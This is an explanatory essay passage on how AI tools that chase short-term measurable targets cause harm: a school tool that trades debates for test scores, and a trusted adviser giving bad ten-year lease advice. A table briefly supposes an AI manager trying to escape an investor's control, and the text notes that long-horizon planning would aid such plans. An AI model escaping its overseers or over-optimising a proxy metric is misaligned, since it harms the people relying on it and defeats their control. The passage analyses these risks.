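| 2 | 4 points | +0.4% |
| 3 | 6 points | +0.3% |
| 4 | 8 points | 0% |
| 5 | 10 points | −0.5% |

If the tools move one hour a term, they reach the best timetable after two terms. But scores keep rising, so the tools continue until no debates or projects are left, long before anyone can see the effect on earnings.

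The early success makes the mistake harder to notice. The first two changes helped the pupils, so anyone who checked then would have found that the tools worked. A teacher who objected to the third change could offer only a suspicion against a year of rising scores.

The school could keep at least three hours for debates and projects, but it doesn't know that three is the right number. It could also measure how well pupils argue and work together, or use records of earlier pupils to estimate the value of those skills. These measurements would help, though the tools might then neglect something else the school doesn't measure.

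Competition between schools would make it harder to stop. If parents compare schools by test scores, a school that moved only two hours would look 6 points worse than a neighbouring school that moved all five. Parents who wanted the best for their children might choose the other school.

The harm arises because the tools are better at short-term goals than long-term ones. If they were as bad at raising test scores as they are at improving students' adult lives, the school would probably have stopped using them and kept its debates.

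### Trusting an adviser beyond its record

AI advisers can cause harm in the same way even if they were never trained on bad measurements. Suppose a shop owner asks an adviser 100 questions about prices and stock, and learns within a month that about 95 of the answers were right. The owner then asks whether to sign a ten-year lease. The adviser is right only half the time on questions like this, but its answer is just as fluent and detailed as before. If the owner alone would have been right 60% of the time, following the adviser makes a good decision less likely.

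The owner cannot learn this from experience, because even a long career includes only a few ten-year leases. The adviser's developer may not know either, since its tests probably use questions whose answers can be checked quickly.

The damage would be greater if many people used the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 owners each have to decide whether to move their shops online. If they decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, between 550 and 650 of them will almost certainly choose correctly. If they all follow one adviser that gives everyone the same answer and is right half the time, there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong.

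Weakness at long-term decisions can therefore prevent harm in some cases and cause it in others.

| Effect of the weakness | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents harm | An AI manager tries to escape the investor's control but can't carry out a two-year plan | The attempt fails, or the investor discovers it |
| It causes harm through trusted advice | An adviser with a good record on monthly decisions recommends a ruinous ten-year lease | The owner signs it |
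| It gives competitors a reason to remove it | A company's AI systems choose slightly worse strategies than human executives do | The company looks for systems that plan better |

The first kind of protection covers only plans that take a long time, and the attack on Hugging Face took days. That protection may also disappear as companies try to avoid the losses in the other two rows. An owner who has lost money on a lease will want an adviser that understands ten-year decisions. A system with that skill would also be better at carrying out a ten-year plan of its own, if it had one.

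Developers could reduce the harm from bad advice without making their systems better at long-term planning. For example, an AI adviser could show its track record separately for questions about the next month, the next year and the next ten years. The ten-year record would be almost empty, so the shop owner would know to ask someone else about the lease.
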